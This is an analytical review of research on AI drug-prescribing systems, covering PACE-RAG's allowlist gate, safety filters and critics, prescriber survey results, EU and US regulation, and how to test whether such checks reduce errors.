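In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US prescribers, three-quarters of them physicians, about AI that prescribes without a clinician approving each decision. Utah is already testing an AI agent that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, and a bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a prescriber.

At most 5% of respondents supported the idea for any kind of new prescription. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for those with them.

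About two-thirds (67.4%) would permit AI prescribing only if the system used calibrated confidence to send uncertain cases to a clinician. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. PACE-RAG's gate gives no such estimate and only checks whether a drug is on the list, regardless of whether it came from one similar patient or seven.

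Respondents' preferences depended on why the AI was uncertain. When several drugs were reasonable choices, 71.0% wanted a summary of the options. When the AI had seen few similar patients, 46.9% wanted only the patient's clinical data, with no recommendation, while 36.9% still wanted the options. If the allowlist contains several suitable drugs, a retrieval system could show them all, including those missing from the model's draft. If the search finds no similar patients, the system could say so and suggest no new drugs.

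LaRocco and colleagues also asked who would be responsible if an AI prescription caused a serious reaction. In all four scenarios, respondents assigned more responsibility on average to organizations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) than to individuals (the clinician and the patient). But respondents assigned very little to the patient, which lowers the average for individuals. The gap between organizations and individuals was smallest when the AI reported low confidence and the clinician reviewed the case and agreed.

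Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The survey measured what these prescribers would accept, which may differ from what would keep patients safe.

### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and organizations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. People must also be able to oversee and override these systems, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. Vinas and colleagues note that the Act expects humans to validate or reject AI output in high-risk fields such as health care, but their experiments suggest that a legal duty to supervise won't by itself make supervision effective.

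Software that recommends drugs for individual patients would normally count as high-risk, because EU law treats it as a medical device that needs outside assessment. The Act's duties for such devices were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. LaRocco and colleagues report that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance from January 2026 distinguished more clearly between exempt and regulated software and placed autonomous agents in the regulated group. The FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service when they wrote.

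If the log records only "added" or "removed", a clinician has very little basis for reviewing the decision. The program could link each drug to the passage that recommends it when the allowlist is built from guidelines. If the list is built from past prescriptions, the evidence is other patients' medical notes, and the hospital would have to remove identifying details before showing them, while leaving enough for the clinician to judge whether those patients were really similar.

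## Whether gated systems make fewer errors

Checking a draft before it becomes a prescription can remove many wrong drugs, especially when the draft is poor. But on the Korean data, PACE-RAG also drops most of the correct new drugs in its drafts, and no published result measures the effect of its gate separately from the steps around it.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would compare the same model with and without the gate, using the same drafts and allowlists. This would take little work, because the gate only deletes drugs from a draft, so the draft is what the patient would have received without it. Researchers could run the system once and have clinicians judge every new drug in the drafts, without telling them which ones the gate had removed.

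The test also needs patients who should start a new drug. If everyone's treatment should stay the same, a gate that blocks everything gets a perfect score. When some patients need a change, each new drug in a draft has one of four outcomes:

| | The gate lets it through | The gate removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient needs the drug | Correct addition | Wrongful rejection |
| The patient doesn't need it | Needless or harmful addition | Correct rejection |

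Jiang and colleagues measured both kinds of error using STOPP/START, a pair of checklists for older patients. Their program triggered 58% fewer STOPP warnings about unsuitable drugs than RETAIN, an older neural network, and included 34% more of the drugs that START recommends. But the two programs have almost nothing in common, so the comparison can't show which part made the difference.

Measuring the rate of a rare error takes a large test. If *n* prescriptions contain no invented drug, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 767 Korean visits, that limit is about one in 250, and the uncertainty is larger still because the visits come from only 64 patients.

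### PACE-RAG against other systems

Huh and colleagues compared PACE-RAG with several systems that use the same two small models. One of them, MultiQueryRetrieval, rewords each search in several ways and merges the results. The scores are F1 out of 100:

| System | Korean data, Qwen3-8B | Korean data, Llama 3.1 8B | Boston data, Qwen3-8B | Boston data, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft prompt alone | 75.57 | 49.96 | 34.20 | 24.73 |
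| Guideline passages in the prompt | 69.67 | 50.60 | 27.51 | 26.69 |
| MultiQueryRetrieval | 74.87 | 30.87 | 36.99 | 27.56 |
| MedReflect | 73.11 | 62.67 | 37.65 | 28.87 |
| TreatRAG | 74.86 | 56.62 | 41.12 | 35.28 |
| PACE-RAG | 80.84 | 76.30 | 47.22 | 36.93 |

PACE-RAG wins every column. But with Llama 3.1 8B, it does worse on both datasets than simply copying the previous prescription.

Programs trained on the hospital's records also beat it in Boston, where SafeDrug scored 53.80 and LEADER 57.41. That comparison is only approximate because the researchers dropped test visits that SafeDrug could not process.

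A larger model can provide some of the same benefit. Qwen2.5-32B, with no retrieval or gate, scored 78.12 on the Korean data, improving on the smaller model's draft by about half as much as PACE-RAG did. On the Boston data it scored 37.19, an improvement less than a quarter the size of PACE-RAG's.

Precision and recall are more informative about the gate than F1 because together they show roughly how many right and wrong drugs the system recommended for every 100 that physicians prescribed. These counts are approximate because the published scores are averages over visits.

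| | Draft alone: right | Draft alone: wrong | PACE-RAG: right | PACE-RAG: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean data, Qwen3-8B | 76 | 18 | 82 | 16 |
| Korean data, Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | 69 | 80 | 24 |
| Boston data, Qwen3-8B | 29 | 32 | 46 | 35 |
| Boston data, Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 18 | 35 | 36 |

The second row is the best evidence that the gate works. Llama's drafts for Korean patients contained more wrong drugs than right ones, and the full system removed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. Some of these may have been right drugs under names that the scoring didn't recognize. Qwen's drafts were much better to begin with, and the number of wrong drugs in them barely fell, so a gate will probably help less as models improve.

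The number of wrong drug classes rose in Boston, and it doubled with Llama. Forced retention probably explains this increase and most of the rise in correct drugs in every row.

The extra steps add little time. PACE-RAG takes about 3 seconds per patient, compared with 0.8 for the draft alone. Huh and colleagues also generated many drafts for each patient and kept the one that scored best against the physician's prescription. They needed about 12 drafts to match PACE-RAG. The model can therefore often write a better prescription than its first attempt, but outside a test there is no physician's prescription to use in choosing the best draft.

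### What happens to new drugs

PACE-RAG's gate is meant to prevent unsupported drug additions, but PACE-RAG did no better on this than TreatRAG, which has no gate. GPT-4o judged 4.4% of PACE-RAG's changes and 4.3% of TreatRAG's to be unsupported additions.

The comparison may be unfair to PACE-RAG. GPT-4o could count the retrieved cases as support, and TreatRAG retrieves other patients' whole prescriptions, which will contain almost any common drug. Huh and colleagues also don't report how many drugs each system added in total.

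The results for needed drugs are more troubling. The table shows what share of newly prescribed drugs each system correctly added:

| | Draft prompt alone | TreatRAG | PACE-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean data | 5.43% | 15.84% | 0.90% |
| Boston data | 0.43% | 1.04% | 1.54% |

On the Korean data, PACE-RAG loses about five of every six correct new drugs that the draft prompt finds. TreatRAG adds almost 18 times as many correct new drugs as PACE-RAG, but it also makes more errors. With Qwen3-8B, it lists about 85 right drugs and 32 wrong ones for every 100 prescribed, compared with 82 and 16 for PACE-RAG. A clinician who wants ideas for a patient who is getting worse may prefer TreatRAG's longer list. For a stable patient, PACE-RAG is a better choice than TreatRAG, but so is repeating the old prescription.

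In Boston, every system misses more than 98% of the new drug classes, so the differences there mean little.

Two other tests come close to isolating the gate's effect. In one, adding the evidence analysis and the gate together improved F1 on the Korean data, but the analysis may account for some of the gain. In the other, Huh and colleagues added the retrieved drugs directly to the previous prescription, without the gate. F1 fell from 80.06 to 79.90 on the Korean data and rose from 40.57 to 42.87 on the Boston data. The retrieved drugs therefore help somewhat on the Boston data even without the gate, but the full system does clearly better there, with an F1 of 47.22.

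### Interactions and specialists' opinions

PACE-RAG has no list of interacting drugs, so any effect on interactions is a by-product. The DDI rates go in opposite directions on the two datasets:

| | Physicians | Draft prompt alone | TreatRAG | PACE-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean data | 0.2359 | 0.2624 | 0.2360 | 0.2300 |
| Boston data | 0.0696 | 0.0535 | 0.0566 | 0.0635 |

On the Korean data, PACE-RAG has the lowest rate, though only slightly below the physicians'. On the Boston data, its rate is the highest of the three systems but, as Huh and colleagues point out, still below the physicians'.

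The Boston figures understate the change because PACE-RAG's prescriptions are also longer. With Qwen3-8B, they contain about a third more classes than the drafts. If a draft has 10 classes and the final prescription has 13, the number of pairs rises from 45 to 78, and at these rates the number of interacting pairs roughly doubles, from 2.4 to 5.0. Many of those pairs will be combinations the patient was already taking.

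The three Parkinson's specialists who compared PACE-RAG with the guideline system also compared it blind with TreatRAG, again on 30 pairs of answers. They preferred PACE-RAG in 43% of judgments and TreatRAG in 31%, and called 26% a tie. These preferences don't depend on whether an answer matches the physician's list.

Those percentages fit 90 judgments, with 39 for PACE-RAG, 28 for TreatRAG and 23 ties. If the specialists had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The judgments cover only 30 cases, so they are not fully independent.

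PACE-RAG won or tied 76% of the time against the guideline system on overall preference. This measure is generous because it includes ties. TreatRAG won or tied 57% of the time against PACE-RAG, even though it lost that comparison.

### Filters that check for risk

Wang and colleagues come closer to a fair test with SafeRx-Agent, because they report its results with and without its last step, a safety filter. The system passes each patient's record to several language-model "specialists" chosen to fit the patient's conditions, and always to one that covers routine hospital drugs. Each specialist proposes drug classes using a table of diagnoses and the drugs that treat them. A critic merges the proposals and drops those with too little support in the record.

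The filter then checks the remaining classes against tables of interactions and contraindications. A language model decides whether to keep each flagged class. For example, it may keep an interacting pair that the patient has already tolerated.

This filter checks whether a drug is risky, so it would pass a harmless drug that the patient has no reason to take. An allowlist passes a drug only if the retrieved sources support it.

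Wang and colleagues tested the filter with four models on 1,586 MIMIC-IV cases. Their results table defines the last two measures as the share of cases with at least one interaction or contraindication. Each cell gives the result without the filter, then with it:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Interaction | Contraindication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.449 → 0.521 | 0.384 → 0.316 | 53% → 28% | 0.78% → 0.28% |
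| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.356 → 0.361 | 0.552 → 0.510 | 91% → 80% | 0.76% → 0.30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.379 → 0.437 | 0.398 → 0.324 | 67% → 37% | 0.86% → 0.30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.394 → 0.358 | 0.328 → 0.342 | 53% → 36% | 0.44% → 0.37% |

Both kinds of risk fell for every model. Part of the drop was inevitable because the filter and the scoring use the same tables. Shorter prescriptions also have fewer chances to contain an interaction, and GPT-5.2's prescriptions shrank from 8.7 classes to 6.2.

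The filter reduced agreement with physicians, as measured by F1, for all four models, both on this dataset and on MIMIC-III, an older set of records from the same hospital. With GPT-5.2, it removed about 2.5 drug classes per patient, of which the physician had prescribed about 0.7 (estimated by multiplying precision by list length before and after filtering). If the physician's prescriptions were right, roughly one removal in four was wrong, compared with 45% for random deletion. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the filter did little better than random deletion by this measure, at 30% against 36%.

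Recall rose for Qwen3-32B, which shouldn't happen with a filter that only removes drugs. The researchers may have generated new drafts for the filtered version. If so, random variation between runs could also explain some of the change for the other models.

The complete system still looks useful. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for a prescription directly, it had the same F1 as the filtered system, about 0.39. But it listed almost twice as many drug classes, and 72% of its prescriptions contained a drug interaction, compared with 28% for the filtered system.

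The critic resembles an allowlist more than the safety filter does, because it removes drug classes that lack support. With Gemma 3, it cut the number of wrong classes per patient from 9.51 to 6.01 and removed only 0.46 right ones, so about one in nine of its removals was a mistake, compared with about one in four for the safety filter with the same model. Of the classes the critic removed, 96% had each come from only one specialist. A drug class that several specialists proposed usually survived, but the specialists all run on the same model and can make the same mistakes.

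That is encouraging for checks on support, but it doesn't show that an allowlist would do as well, because the critic uses the whole record and can approve a drug that no table lists. The results also can't show whether either check stops invented drugs, because Wang and colleagues discarded any code outside their fixed list before scoring.

Jiang and colleagues run their final interaction check in code, but its threshold is too loose to be an effective safeguard. The program scores each pair of drugs 1.0 for a severe interaction, 0.4 for a moderate one, 0.1 for a minor one and 0 for none. It removes drugs only if the average exceeds 0.5, so a prescription in which every pair had a moderate interaction would pass.

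As expected, removing this check, along with a coded check for contraindications, raised the drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate only slightly, from 1.72% to 1.81%. In another test, a limit of 1.0, which no prescription can exceed, gave almost the same rate as a limit of 0.5 (1.3% and 1.2%). The program's low DDI rate must come from something else, probably the model that criticizes the drafts.

A DDI rate of zero can also be a sign of undertreatment. When the researchers removed that critic, the rate fell to zero, but only because the program prescribed too few drugs to treat the patients' conditions. Even with the critic, the program was sometimes too cautious. In 8 of the 23 worst cases, it responded to the critic's kidney or liver warnings by dropping a whole class of drugs when a lower dose would have been enough.

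### When the retrieved list is wrong

One case from Jiang and colleagues shows what can get past an allowlist. The patient was a 71-year-old man with heart failure, diabetes, an irregular heartbeat and poor kidney function. He was taking metformin for diabetes, warfarin to prevent clots and a statin.

The search's top 20 drugs for the patient included metformin and ketorolac, a painkiller that can damage the kidneys. The model put both in its first draft of 22 drugs. An allowlist made from the same search results would have allowed ketorolac, and forced retention would have kept metformin.

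The critic objected to both drugs, and the model replaced them. Two rounds later, the critic recommended apixaban instead of warfarin because of the bleeding risk. The final list had nine drugs, seven of which matched the eight the physician had prescribed.

Jiang and colleagues then removed the evidence cards, short drug summaries that the search supplies to both models, and the critic no longer made either of its two interventions. This suggests that the critic relied on retrieved facts about each drug, which a plain list of approved names would not contain. But the test involved only one patient, and the model's output varies between runs.

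PACE-RAG's forced-retention rule would have kept warfarin on the patient's list after the switch to apixaban, leaving him with two blood thinners and a serious risk of bleeding.

The critic also made mistakes. It cited a rule against metformin at the patient's level of kidney function, but the usual advice is not to start the drug at that level, and to stop it only when function is worse. His heart failure had become acute, which was a better reason to stop it. In the last round, the program dropped omeprazole as having no specific purpose, although the record listed acid reflux.

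### Evidence and rules in the prompt

Some systems try to prevent errors by giving the model better information before it writes. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (2026) tests this approach on 331 patients with pneumonia at two hospitals in Beijing. An antibiotic for someone admitted with pneumonia is usually one they weren't already taking, so the scores, unlike PACE-RAG's overall F1, measure how well the system chooses new treatment.

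The system gives the model five similar cases, guideline extracts and physician-written rules on matters such as illness severity, contraindications, and liver and kidney function. No gate checks the answer. Two respiratory physicians reviewed each patient's record to decide on the correct treatment.

With DeepSeek-V3, the researchers tested every combination of the three parts on 70 patients from the first hospital:

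| What the model received | F1, drug | F1, drug and dose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's record only | 0.491 | 0.408 |
| Similar cases | 0.625 | 0.566 |
| Guidelines | 0.645 | 0.564 |
| Rules | 0.723 | 0.623 |
| Guidelines and rules | 0.716 | 0.595 |
| Similar cases and guidelines | 0.743 | 0.647 |
| Similar cases and rules | 0.784 | 0.712 |
| All three | 0.811 | 0.754 |

The rules helped most on their own, raising precision from 0.477 to 0.810 and recall from 0.538 to 0.693. A gate that only deletes recommendations can't raise recall. With only 70 patients, though, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

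At the second hospital, the full system scored 0.861 for the drug and 0.850 for the drug and dose, compared with 0.416 and 0.313 for the model alone. That hospital was probably an easier test, because quinolones made up 72% of the antibiotics there and most patients received only one drug.

Physicians also reviewed 45 of the system's errors and considered 43 safe but not ideal and 2 potentially unsafe. In both of the potentially unsafe cases, the model had not sufficiently accounted for the patient's liver or kidney function, even though the prompt included rules for doing so. Doses were less accurate for patients with liver or kidney problems, with an F1 of 0.706 against 0.794 for other patients. Code could apply dosing rules like those in the prompt every time by comparing laboratory results with dose limits.

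In a random sample of 50 answers, the physicians found no clinically significant hallucinations, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of about 6%.

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest before-and-after comparison. Qwen3-14B checked 213 prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital for problems, first without the drug labels and then with the official label text for each drug. A conventional program looked up each label by drug code, so it could not return a similar drug's label by mistake.

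The model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions without the labels and 10 with them. Adding the labels fixed 33 cases and introduced one new error. Most of the remaining hallucinations concerned interactions, usually in prescriptions with more than two drugs. The test favors the labels somewhat, because the researchers counted a statement as a hallucination if it contradicted the label or established guidance. About a quarter of the hallucinations remained even with the answer in the prompt, which is a good reason to check the output as well.

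The study also shows the value of letting a person make the final decision. Experts judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate. With the labels, the model flagged all 62, along with 15 of the 151 acceptable ones. Automatically blocking every flagged prescription would have wrongly stopped those 15. Two junior pharmacists who reviewed the flags correctly dismissed 10 of the 15 but also dismissed one real problem. Without the model, they had missed 28 of the 62.

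This supports holding a refused drug for review instead of deleting it. But none of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction or a confirmed contraindication, so the results don't apply to those risks.

*A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger improvement over a plain model. Its system, DrugGPT, looks up diseases, symptoms and drugs on Drugs.com, in the research database PubMed and on the website of Britain's National Health Service. It reached an F1 of 40.8 when listing suitable drugs for patients in 500 online consultations, compared with 14.1 for GPT-4 and 20.2 for Claude 3 Opus. Its precision was 48.3%, so more than half of the drugs it listed were not the doctor's choices. DrugGPT also differs from those older models in its training and prompts, so the gain can't be attributed to retrieval alone.

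### Systems in use

Amazon Pharmacy has tested MEDIC, a guarded language model system, in its daily work. MEDIC turns a physician's directions into clear instructions for the patient, such as "Take 1 tablet by mouth twice daily". A model picks out the parts of the directions, including the dose and frequency, and a program assembles them using pharmacy rules and safety checks. In results published in 2024, MEDIC reduced near misses (errors that staff caught before they reached a patient) by 33%.

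This is stronger evidence than a test on old records, but the task is much narrower. The physician has already chosen the drug, and the original directions show what the instructions should contain.

In Utah's renewal pilot, the list of 192 permitted drugs works like a formulary, because it is the same for every patient and involves no search for similar cases. The agent only renews prescriptions, so the patient must also have been prescribed the drug already. An invented drug name would fail both conditions, so the agent doesn't need a retrieved allowlist to exclude it.

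The main danger in renewing a prescription is that the patient should no longer be taking the drug, or should be taking a different dose. A test of the pilot would therefore need to measure how often the agent renewed a prescription that a clinician would have stopped or changed, and how often it refused one that the patient needed.
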